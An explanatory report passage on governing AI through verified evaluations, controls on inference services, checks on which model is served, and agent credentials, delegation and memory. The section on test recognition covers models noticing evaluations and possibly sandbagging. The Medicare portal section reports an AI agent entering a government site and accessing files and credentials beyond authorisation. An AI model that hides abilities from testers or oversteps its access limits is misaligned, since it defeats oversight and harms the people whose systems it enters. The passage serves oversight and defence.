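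Compression also complicates testing because it can make a model less capable. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model. The prototype can prove that one file is a compressed version of the other, but a regulator who tested the compressed file might underestimate the model that customers use.

Leading models are also far too big for this design. A trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight needs the memory of at least 25 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, but in 2025 the protected AI chips that Schnabl and colleagues considered couldn't yet work together in one sealed environment. The parties could depend less on a single hardware maker by repeating the test on hardware from several makers and deciding later whose signature to believe. But every device would then have access to their secrets, and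 one broken device could leak them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded government.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has also used sealed environments for evaluations, though Schnabl and colleagues consider its approach too narrow and too hard to reproduce. Zero-knowledge proofs, which don't rely on a chip maker, are still orders of magnitude slower. All of these methods are better suited to running a fixed list of questions than to testing by human experts, who change their approach as they learn where a model is weak.

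### When the model recognises the test

A verified score can still mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts to study whether models can tell tests from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, roughly one transcript in eight included a remark from the model that it might be in a test. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had seen so many such remarks from Claude Opus 4.6 that the group didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

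A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and if it remarks on the test, testers at least have a warning. But a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. The worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. If a model hid its knowledge of weapons during a test in a sealed environment, the hardware would sign the score as authentic even though it made the model look safer than it is.

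Testers can make their questions look more like real use, and they can examine the model's internal workings for signs that it is holding back. These checks require more than a customer's access, so Brundage and colleagues include them from AAL-2 upwards. When a model fails at a dangerous task, a tester with only a customer's access can't tell whether it lacks the ability, is hiding it or needs better instructions.

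Tests therefore give stronger evidence of danger than of safety. If a model designs a working weapon in a test, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, a more skilled tester might still get it to succeed a month later. A dangerous result is thus solid evidence for blocking release, but the case for permitting release after a clean result depends on how hard the testers tried. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that even a perfectly verified score shows only that a model met the technical rule. Someone still has to establish that models scoring below the limit are safe enough, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is too immature to do this for many important properties.

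## The case for rules on the running service

Most tests of a model happen before release, when nobody knows who will use it or what they will ask. After release, every request and every answer passes through the service that runs the model. Advocates of governing inference would put the rules there, because that is where useful or dangerous help reaches someone. A test might show that a model can explain how to break into a water company's control system, but the company running the model can see that one account has asked for this forty times today, refuse to answer and close the account.

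Models' abilities also depend increasingly on the computation they do while answering. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, and software can check whether an answer is right. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent, without further training. Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that all three leave out computation at the time of use.

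More governments can also set rules for services than for other layers. Few countries make advanced chips or have companies that train leading models, but nearly all have residents who use those models. Drawing on work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, Ansari argues that much of the world has no effective leverage over any other layer.

### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

The September 2026 version of Ansari's *Beyond Training* sorts 20 mechanisms for governing inference by purpose and readiness. It bases its ratings on academic papers and on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, collected in May 2026.

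| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Token counts; counts of reasoning and cached tokens; logs of the serving region; caller identity and request logs | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; records of sources the model retrieved; visible reasoning | Access by licence; output filters; geographic limits; rate limits; agent permissions; sealed-off tools; suspension |
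| Near term (2 to 3 years) | Classifying requests by which parts of the model they activate | Attestation from a trusted execution environment | |
| Needs research (5 to 10 years) | | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware certificate for each answer | |
| Speculative | Power and cost of each request | | |

In this table, "deployable" means that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, Ansari counts reports of capability tests as deployable because providers' tools produce them. But no provider signs the results cryptographically, so readers have to trust whoever wrote the report.

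The other deployable entries under verification have similar weaknesses. The model writes its own citations, and its visible reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. A provider can use its signatures on tool calls to check its own records, but outsiders can't yet use them to prove where a call came from. The three mechanisms that could prove to an outsider which model produced an answer (attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware certificates) still need development.

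The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. The second rater agreed with Ansari on five of the seven mechanisms and was one step more cautious about the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning. Ansari reports their agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting gives partial credit for near misses, and the unweighted figure is 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement would have changed either figure considerably.

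### What providers already record and control

Providers count tokens because they charge for them. Each answer from Anthropic's service, for example, comes with the number of tokens the model read and wrote, how many came from a cache of earlier work, and how many it used for reasoning. The reasoning count may interest a regulator most, since it indicates how much computation went into an answer. A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a million tokens from a model with 100 billion weights take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. A regulator could have providers add up this computation for each customer and look more closely at the heaviest users.

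Providers also limit how fast customers can use a model. Anthropic's first paid tier allows 50 requests a minute and its fourth allows 4,000. A rule could keep customers on a low limit until they prove who they are. But customers often can't see a model's reasoning tokens, so they depend on the provider's count. Providers that charge by the token have an incentive to overstate that count, though a legal limit would give those near it a reason to understate it.

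Software that calls one of these services sends a secret key belonging to an account, so the provider can link each request to a customer. OpenAI keeps its logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, and approved customers can opt out of having their content stored. Google's documents list a retention period of 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An investigator who learned of an attack ten weeks later would find nothing in OpenAI's abuse logs. Having an account also doesn't mean that the customer's identity has been verified. Anthropic asks for identity documents only in certain circumstances, and Ansari doesn't consider any of these systems equivalent to a bank's customer checks.

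An output filter is a separate check on what the model produces, and often on what users send it. The four companies have built theirs differently:

- Amazon sells a filter that customers configure themselves.
- Anthropic runs its own on its servers and notifies the customer's software of a refusal.
- OpenAI offers a free moderation service, which the customer's software has to call.
- Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm, such as hate speech, but doesn't let them change its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information.

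A law that required only "output filtering" could therefore let the customer decide how strict the filter is, or whether to use it at all.

Filters miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 harmless requests, more than 100 for each dangerous one it caught. Blocking every flagged request would frustrate customers, and sending them all to human reviewers would expose thousands of innocent conversations.

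Geographic limits can apply to where customers are or to where the processing happens. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, and Anthropic lets customers choose between processing in the United States and anywhere. One request can still involve four countries, each of which may have its own rules: the user's, the provider's, the chip designer's and the data centre's.

Resellers make it easier to get round limits on customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, including in countries those companies don't serve. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) The reseller uses its own keys, so even if it passes requests to the real model, the original provider logs the reseller's account, not the person making the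 request.

Suspension is the last resort. Anthropic's policy describes steps from slowing a customer's access to suspending and then terminating it, and OpenAI retires old models after giving notice. Withdrawing a whole model at short notice is harder than suspending one customer, because a hospital or bank may have built software on that model. A regulator with emergency powers would need to decide in advance how much notice such users should get. A suspended customer can come back under another name if the provider doesn't check identities.

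These controls are most useful against ordinary misuse. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against a user with moderate resources and 3 against a state. The controls give less protection against a hostile operator, who can switch many of them off.

### Proving which model is running

All of these controls are less useful if the provider isn't running the model it claims. A provider can save money by using a smaller model, or by quantizing the advertised one, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory and computation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this substitution when the provider does it for every request and dilution when it does it for only some. Dilution is harder to detect because most of the answers still come from the advertised model. In either case, safety tests on that model may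 not apply to the answers customers get.

A trusted execution environment could give customers direct evidence of which model answered by attaching a signed hash of the weights to each answer, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues. Customers' software could compare that hash with the one testers published, even if the weights are secret. In their prototype, the trusted execution environment itself roughly doubled the running cost.

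But customers can use attestation only if the provider offers it. Google and Amazon already rent out sealed environments, and Nvidia's H100 supports them, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered attestation through its ordinary model service. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology, and thinks providers could comply with a requirement to offer it within two to three years.

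A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone could check the proof that came with an answer, but only the provider could create it, which takes an enormous amount of computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If each token needs its own pass, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. A 2025 system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

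Auditing only a sample of answers avoids most of this overhead. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this with verifiable computation, which uses cryptographic methods to show that someone did a calculation correctly. The paper reports that this reduces the number of requests a service can handle by less than 1 per cent. If a provider used a cheaper model for 10 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. For this to work, the provider has to commit to a record of every answer before it learns which ones the auditor will choose.

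### Re-running a sample of answers

A checker who has the weights can run the model again instead of asking for a proof. This is often three to five times faster than producing the original answer, because a model normally writes one token at a time, while the checker already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together. Rounding differences complicate this check, as they do checks on training. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers.

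*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token. Large activations are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, so the provider records the 128 largest from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker recomputes the activations and allows for small differences. In tests on four models, the method made no errors distinguishing the right model from the others. It also detected hidden changes to the instructions, including a short one telling the model to always praise tacos.

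The fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the answer. A provider could write the text with a cheap model, then run it once through the expensive one to produce the fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss this. The method would also have trouble telling 8-bit calculations from 16-bit ones if the provider and the checker used different hardware.

DiFR closes the first of these gaps by also checking the random choices. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that lets anyone with the same software generate them again. Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "The customer has not yet", and the checker uses the seed to compute totals of 5.5 for "paid", 5.4 for "replied" and −1 for "banana". If the provider returned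 "replied", rounding could explain the difference of 0.1 from the top total, but a difference of 6.5 for "banana" would suggest that something is wrong.

More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. With batches of 300 tokens, the method gave a 4-bit model a more suspicious score than an honestly served one over 99.9 per cent of the time. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one model, the standard score couldn't detect a slight increase in randomness when honest providers used different chips. At $3 per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens would cost about 3 cents.

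Anyone can use these methods on a service that runs an open-weight model. For a closed model, only the developer, perhaps checking its cloud partners, or an inspector it trusts with the weights could use them. DiFR also requires the provider to accept the customer's seed. Customers can avoid needing a seed by asking for answers without randomness, but a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and use the proper model only for them.

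Karvonen and colleagues tried this simpler check in November 2025 on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, sending 2,000 prompts to each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, though Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of their difference. A customer can therefore use the test to detect that a service's setup is unusual, but not to show that its model is worse.

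### Statistical tests by customers

Customers can also test a service without any help from the provider, using only its answers. In October 2026 the company TokenRhythm Technologies published *API-TAIL* (2026), a test designed to catch dilution:

1. The customer sends 200 different prompts to the service.
2. The customer runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer is to it. The score is the answer's surprise minus the average the model would expect, divided by the standard deviation.
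3. The customer adjusts the local model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until the scores average about zero. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, and this step removes most of that shift.
4. The customer counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, the service fails.

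An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. The researchers simulated thousands of audits using real answers from 26 services they considered honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each service. When 10 per cent of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where those answers came from the previous version of the same model. These results come from TokenRhythm's test of its own method, so an independent trial would be worth having.

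The company's test needs the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a suspect service with the official one, using the limits of what each model knows as a fingerprint. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that replaces the model behind its own official service, because the fingerprint used for comparison would change too. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty compressed models in public registries, cites earlier research that found that checks based only on a model's answers don't reliably detect quantization or partial substitution.

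### An audit of resellers

Zhang and colleagues used tests of this kind on the shadow APIs. They had found the 17 services by searching the software published with research papers, and 187 papers had used them. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three popular services, making 24 combinations, and gave the official services the same tasks. They repeated each experiment three times. To identify the models, they used LLMmap, which sends specially designed prompts and compares the replies with those of known models.

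Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. On safety tests, some resold models got harmfulness scores nearly twice as high as the official ones, while others scored lower. Published safety research that relied on these services may therefore describe the wrong model.

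A fingerprint can't prove which model answered, and a mismatch doesn't show that the reseller meant to deceive anyone. The researchers also don't extend their results to the other 14 services. The market they studied is unusually opaque, with 15 of the 17 services run by people who don't clearly identify themselves, so the failure rate is weak evidence about large cloud companies. The study does show that customers can pay for a named model for months without noticing that they may be getting another.

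### Who holds the logs

The provider of a commercial service writes and stores its logs and can usually edit them, so an auditor who asks for last month's requests sees only what the provider chooses to hand over. Providers could make later changes detectable by sending a hash of each hour's log to several outside organisations. But a hash doesn't show that the log was complete when it was hashed. An auditor could test this by sending requests from ordinary accounts and checking whether they appear in the log, though this test would miss a separate service that the provider ran secretly and left out of the log.

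Better logs also mean less privacy. People ask AI systems about illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies give them unpublished plans. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and notes that the limits set on it by laws such as the EU's data protection regulation are unsettled. Keeping full conversations for a year would help investigators but would also create a record that thieves could steal and governments could search for other purposes.

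Providers could reduce the conflict by keeping token counts and account details for longer than the conversations. A regulator could then identify customers with unusual usage but not see what they had asked. Sealed environments could also hide requests from the provider's staff while an automatic filter inside checked the content. But if the filter flagged something, a person would often have to read it to check whether the filter was right.

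None of this applies to people who run models on their own machines. A model with 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. The laptop's owner has no account for anyone to suspend and doesn't have to keep a log or use a filter. Networks such as Petals split a large model among many people's computers, so no single operator handles the whole request. Ansari's ratings cover only the major commercial providers. For private machines, Ansari relies instead on controls over chips, but those controls cover the chips in large data centres, and a laptop's chip is far too weak to come under them.

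## The case for rules on agents: identity, permissions and memory

A model on a private laptop still has to send requests to other people's computers to book a flight, pay a bill or fetch someone else's file. The airline, the bank and the file's owner each see a request, even if nobody but the laptop's owner can see the model's computation. Advocates of rules on agents would put the checks where these requests are received, because the recipients need to know whose agent it is, what it may do and, afterwards, what it did.

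Before discussing an account with a customer's accountant, a bank asks for the customer's signed authorization and keeps a copy. If AI agents carried a similar document that software could verify, every business they dealt with could check it without relying on the agent's operator or waiting for a regulator. Each business would also keep its own record, which the operator couldn't alter. Businesses have their own reasons to check, since a payment company that follows an impostor's instructions may have to cover the loss.

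Permissions also limit the damage an agent can do, whatever is wrong with the model. If the payment system blocks refunds over £50, it blocks them whether the agent has misread an order, been tricked or learned to deceive its testers.

### What an agent credential contains

Ordinary passwords work poorly for agents because anyone who has the password can do everything the account allows. Services can't recognise an agent by its habits either. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, notes that the same prompt can lead an agent to do materially different things each time.

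An agent credential is a short signed document that ties together the operator who answers for the agent, the agent's own identifier, the model it runs on, the actions it may take and an expiry time. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes issuing one, without the entry for the model, like this:

1. The agent's software drafts a credential with the identifiers of the agent and its user, the task, the permissions and the period of validity.
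2. The user passes a biometric check, which shows that the person at the device is the agent's owner.
3. The software signs the credential with the owner's private key and stores it.

In a company, the issuer would more likely be a server that manages staff accounts. A service that receives the credential checks its signature and expiry time, then checks that the request is among the actions it permits. The service can also require the agent to sign a fresh random number with the agent's own key, which someone who had copied only the credential couldn't do.

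The model entry is the hardest to trust, because the signature proves only that the operator named a particular model, not that the operator is running it. Confirming which model is running would require attestation.

Agents also read messages from strangers, who may try to trick them into revealing their keys. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a separate program, a custodian, holds the keys. When the agent requests an operation, the custodian checks the agent's permission and carries out the operation itself.

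### A refund agent with a £50 limit

Suppose an online shop lets an agent refund up to £50 at a time and £500 a day, and the shop's payment company enforces both limits. A customer returns a £30 kettle.

1. The agent sends the payment company a signed request with the order number, the amount and its credential.
2. The payment company checks the signatures and the expiry time, and confirms that the shop hasn't cancelled the credential.
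3. It compares £30 with the £50 limit and with what remains of the day's £500.
4. It sets aside £30 of the remaining allowance and issues a permission that works once, for this refund only.
5. It pays the customer and sends the shop a signed receipt.

The payment company has to check the daily limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if £40 remained and two £30 requests arrived together, both could pass before the system subtracted either. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol, for both people and agents, that reserves the amount this way before issuing a single-use credential. Single use also stops a thief from reusing a copy of a valid request.

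The shop and the payment company each keep the signed request and receipt. If the shop later claims that its agent asked for only £20, the payment company can produce the agent's signature on a request for £30.

None of this shows that the customer deserved the refund. A fraudster who talks the agent into ten £50 refunds passes every check and costs the shop £500. But the shop knew before it switched the agent on that it could lose at most that much in a day.

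### Passing on part of an agent's authority

Agents often hand work to other agents. The refund agent might send claims about damaged goods to a second agent that examines customers' photographs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, calls this recursive delegation. It uses "scope attenuation" for the principle that permissions should narrow at each step.

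The refund agent could add a signed note to its credential that limits the photo agent to damaged goods, £20 per refund and one hour. The photo agent then presents the whole chain, and the payment company checks every signature back to the shop and applies the tightest limits. If the photo agent adds a note for £200, the £20 limit still applies. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes a similar test. A request passes only if every credential and every link in the chain is valid and the information about cancellations is recent.

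Narrowing each permission doesn't limit the total. If the refund agent let ten helpers pay out up to £100 a day each, every helper's limit would be lower than the agent's own £500, but together they could pay out £1,000 a day. The payment company still has to keep a running total for the shop.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal proof that one agent without a verifiable identity undermines the checks on every agent after it in the chain. If nobody can verify the photo agent, the payment company can't tell whether the report of a broken kettle came from that agent or from an impersonator.

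The owner of the data may have no say in which agents get access to it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examines a design in which anyone who holds a permission can pass it to an agent, and each agent can pass it on to another. A researcher with access to a hospital's records could authorise an agent, which could authorise a contractor's agent, without the hospital approving either.

### Cancelling a credential

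A signature stays mathematically valid after the shop stops trusting the agent. The shop can issue credentials that last only an hour, but a thief has up to an hour to use a stolen one. It can also publish a list of cancelled credentials for the payment company to check before every refund. Cancelling a credential then blocks the next refund, but if the list is offline, the payment company must either refuse honest customers or pay without checking. The design in *Subjects, Not Authors* looks up the agent's current authority at each request instead of reading it from a credential, so it also depends on a central record being online.

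Cancelling one agent also affects the agents it authorised. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that treats permissions as a network and cancels individual links in it. Suppose the refund agent and the warehouse manager have both authorised the photo agent. If the shop cancels the refund agent, the photo agent can keep working under the manager's authority, and loses access only when no valid path remains. How to handle refunds that either agent has already paid is a legal question for the shop.

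### The standards and who uses them

Most proposals extend OAuth, the system that lets one website use a person's account on another. OAuth is already widely used, but *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new protocol for agents, criticises it for depending on central servers and not recording the chain of delegation. The paper lists seven properties that agent identity needs and finds that no existing solution has more than four.

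The two main protocols for connecting agents leave much of this optional. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools, has rules for authorisation based on OAuth, but developers don't have to use them. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the open internet and examined 119 by hand, all of which showed their internal lists of tools to anyone who asked. In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, each agent describes itself on a "card", and *AIP* notes that nothing ties the description to evidence.

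Signed web requests have made more progress. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request it sends to a website. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in July 2025, and Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, can check the signatures. A signature shows who operates the agent but not which user the agent is acting for or what that user allowed it to do.

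Payment companies are building on similar ideas. *Provable Authority* describes three such systems:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the purchase.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify an agent.

Google announced its protocol in September 2025 with support from more than 60 organisations, but support at a launch is weak evidence of use.

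The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It also asked for comments on a proposed project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Neither step requires anyone to issue a credential.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for public registries on Ethereum, has no central issuer. Ethereum is a blockchain stored on many independent computers. One registry lists agents, another collects feedback on them, and a third records the results of checks on their work. The registries went live in January 2026 and received tens of thousands of entries within weeks. But anyone can register an agent for a small fee, and one owner can create many accounts to praise it, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many agents do useful work. The blockchain makes it hard to alter an entry secretly, but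 doesn't verify that the entry was true.

### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent was looking for figures on public spending per person in Victoria on medicines for skin conditions. The portal held totals, not individual patients' records.

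Documents that the government released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident, having reviewed records of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
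| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Services Australia heard about the intrusion 83 days after it happened, and the flawed portal stayed online for 88 days. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI had spent 29 of those days "validating and investigating the facts". The government then took nine days to pass the news from the mailbox to the prime minister's office.

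If the agent had signed its requests and the portal had logged the signatures, Services Australia's records would have contained OpenAI's name on 19 June. Staff might still have missed it that day, but after OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, any agency could have searched its logs for OpenAI's signature. Instead, the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to find the incident in its own files.

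The government also depended on OpenAI to learn what the agent had done. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September gave the same assurance. By 29 September, OpenAI's account had changed. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent had accessed internal files and credentials, though OpenAI still found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

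OpenAI's agents had visited three other Australian public bodies. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described those visits as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The documents released in November show that the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal.

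People also disagreed about whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. Three days later, OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways they weren't authorised to. A signature would have shown whose agent it was, but not whether a site with an open guest entrance had forbidden what the agent did. To settle that, investigators would also need the site's published permissions and a full record of the agent's requests.

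Without signatures, outsiders have to guess who owns an agent from the traces it leaves. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (2026) describes how a researcher linked traffic at a United Nations statistics site to OpenAI, partly through labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1". Anyone could have typed that label, and OpenAI hadn't confirmed the agents were its own. Sometimes there is no such clue. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both the model and the operator as unknown in one case from October 2026.

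### What agents remember

A credential controls what an agent may do today, but the agent's memory can affect its actions months later. The shop's refund agent might store facts about customers ("Mrs Shah prefers email"), summaries of conversations, a list of past refunds, and its own conclusions, such as "customers who send photographs are usually honest".

The agent's vendor usually stores these notes as text. Many systems also convert each note into an embedding, a list of numbers the software uses to find notes on similar subjects. One remark from a customer can therefore be stored as a sentence, as part of a summary, as an embedding and in a backup.

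EU data protection law already contains some of the rules that could apply to an agent's memory, where it holds notes about identifiable people. Mrs Shah can ask for a copy of what the agent has stored about her, and in many circumstances she can have it deleted. The shop must not keep the notes longer than it needs them. But Mrs Shah can't confirm that every copy has been deleted, for the same reason that an inspector can't confirm the deletion of a model's weights.

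A duty to delete can also conflict with other legal duties. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order to keep new conversations lasted until late September.

A portability rule would let people take an assistant's memories to a competitor. EU law gives people a right to move data they have provided, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions that a company draws from that data. A customer could take her stated preference for email, but probably not what the agent inferred about her honesty.

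A stricter rule would require the user or the shop, rather than the model provider, to store the agent's memory and send the model only the notes it needs for each request. The provider couldn't lose, sell or hand over notes it had never received, and the shop could change providers without losing its notes. But the provider would still see the notes in each request and could build a profile from them unless another rule stopped it from keeping them. The shop would also have to protect the notes it stores from thieves.

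Investigators also need to know which notes an agent used when it acted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from the source data through the model's inference and decision to the action and its effects, with a separate entry for each handoff between agents. If a refund were disputed, the shop could then see whether the agent had relied on the customer's message, a note from last year or another agent's report.

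### A log that reveals changes

Such a record is useful only if people can tell when someone has changed it. A hash-chained log makes changes detectable by calculating each entry's fingerprint, or hash, from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint. Real hashes are long and practically impossible to forge, but simple arithmetic can show the idea. In this simplified version, each fingerprint is three times the previous one plus the refund amount, keeping only the last two digits and starting from zero.

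| Entry | Refund | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 2 to £15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | £45 | 05 | 75 |
| 3 | £30 | 45 | 55 |
| 4 | £50 | 85 | 15 |

For entry 2, three times 20 plus 45 is 105, which leaves 05. Changing that refund to £15 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The shop could recalculate all of them to hide the change, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the last fingerprint. If the payment company received the fingerprint 85 that evening and the log's last fingerprint is now 15, the mismatch is evidence of tampering.

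Suppose instead that the shop never logs the £30 refund. The log then has three entries, £20, £45 and £50, with fingerprints 20, 05 and 65. The payment company receives 65 that evening, and the log still ends in 65 when an auditor checks it a year later. The arithmetic is correct despite the missing refund because the chain covers only what the shop logged.

The auditor can find the missing refund by comparing the log with the payment company's receipts. This works for actions that involve another party, but if the agent's software uses one of the agent's notes to itself without logging it, the auditor usually has no outside record to check against.

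A log that nobody can change also seems to conflict with a customer's right to deletion. To avoid this, engineers can keep the customer's details in a separate file and put only a hash of them in the log. The shop can then delete the file without breaking the chain. Someone could still guess a short note and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the shop should add a long random number to the details before hashing them and delete that number along with the file.

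### How memories affect behaviour

Even a complete and accurate memory can be hard to interpret. Tallam argues in *Layered Mutability* that a reviewer can read everything an agent has stored without knowing how strongly each note will affect its decisions. Small changes, each reasonable, could gradually lead to behaviour that nobody authorised.

Tallam tested part of this argument on an agent using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. The agent started with a written description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam then replaced that description with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

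A second model, gpt-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five difficult tasks, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the quick, decisive style. The original agent scored 2.0 and the changed agent 7.0. After Tallam restored the description, the score fell only to 5.4, so (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68, of the original shift remained.

The result suggests that an operator who removes a bad instruction should also examine what the agent stored while the instruction was in force. It is weaker evidence that memory influences agents in hidden ways, because a reviewer who read notes praising speed might well have predicted hasty answers. The test also covered only one model family, and a model from that family did the scoring.

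Tallam's later pilot study used ten tasks and two models, gpt-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The memories were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, and a program measured how far the models' answers to the tasks differed from their original ones. After Tallam restored the description, 78 per cent of the change, measured by meaning, remained for gpt-4o-mini and 80 per cent for Claude. But adding almost any text to a prompt can alter the answer, and Tallam concedes that the pilot can't separate this effect from a lasting influence of the earlier description.

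The length of the answers in the pilot supports the argument about hidden influence more directly. Under the original description, gpt-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters without the memories and 575 with them, probably because the stored answers were brief. Someone checking the memories for dangerous content would have found only harmless facts about software, yet the agent gave much shorter advice on matters such as security breaches.

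Inspectors could look for such effects by giving an agent the same tasks with and without its memory. Operators can easily make this comparison because they can detach a memory file and put it back. They would need to repeat it often, since an agent may add notes every day.

### Agents without credentials, and too much identification

Credentials restrict only the agents that present them. A criminal's agent can send unsigned requests or imitate a person using a web browser. A bank can refuse every request without a valid credential, but public libraries and statistics portals serve anonymous visitors, and refusing all unsigned requests would block people too. The rules therefore work best where a service already needs to know who is using it, such as when it moves money or opens private files.

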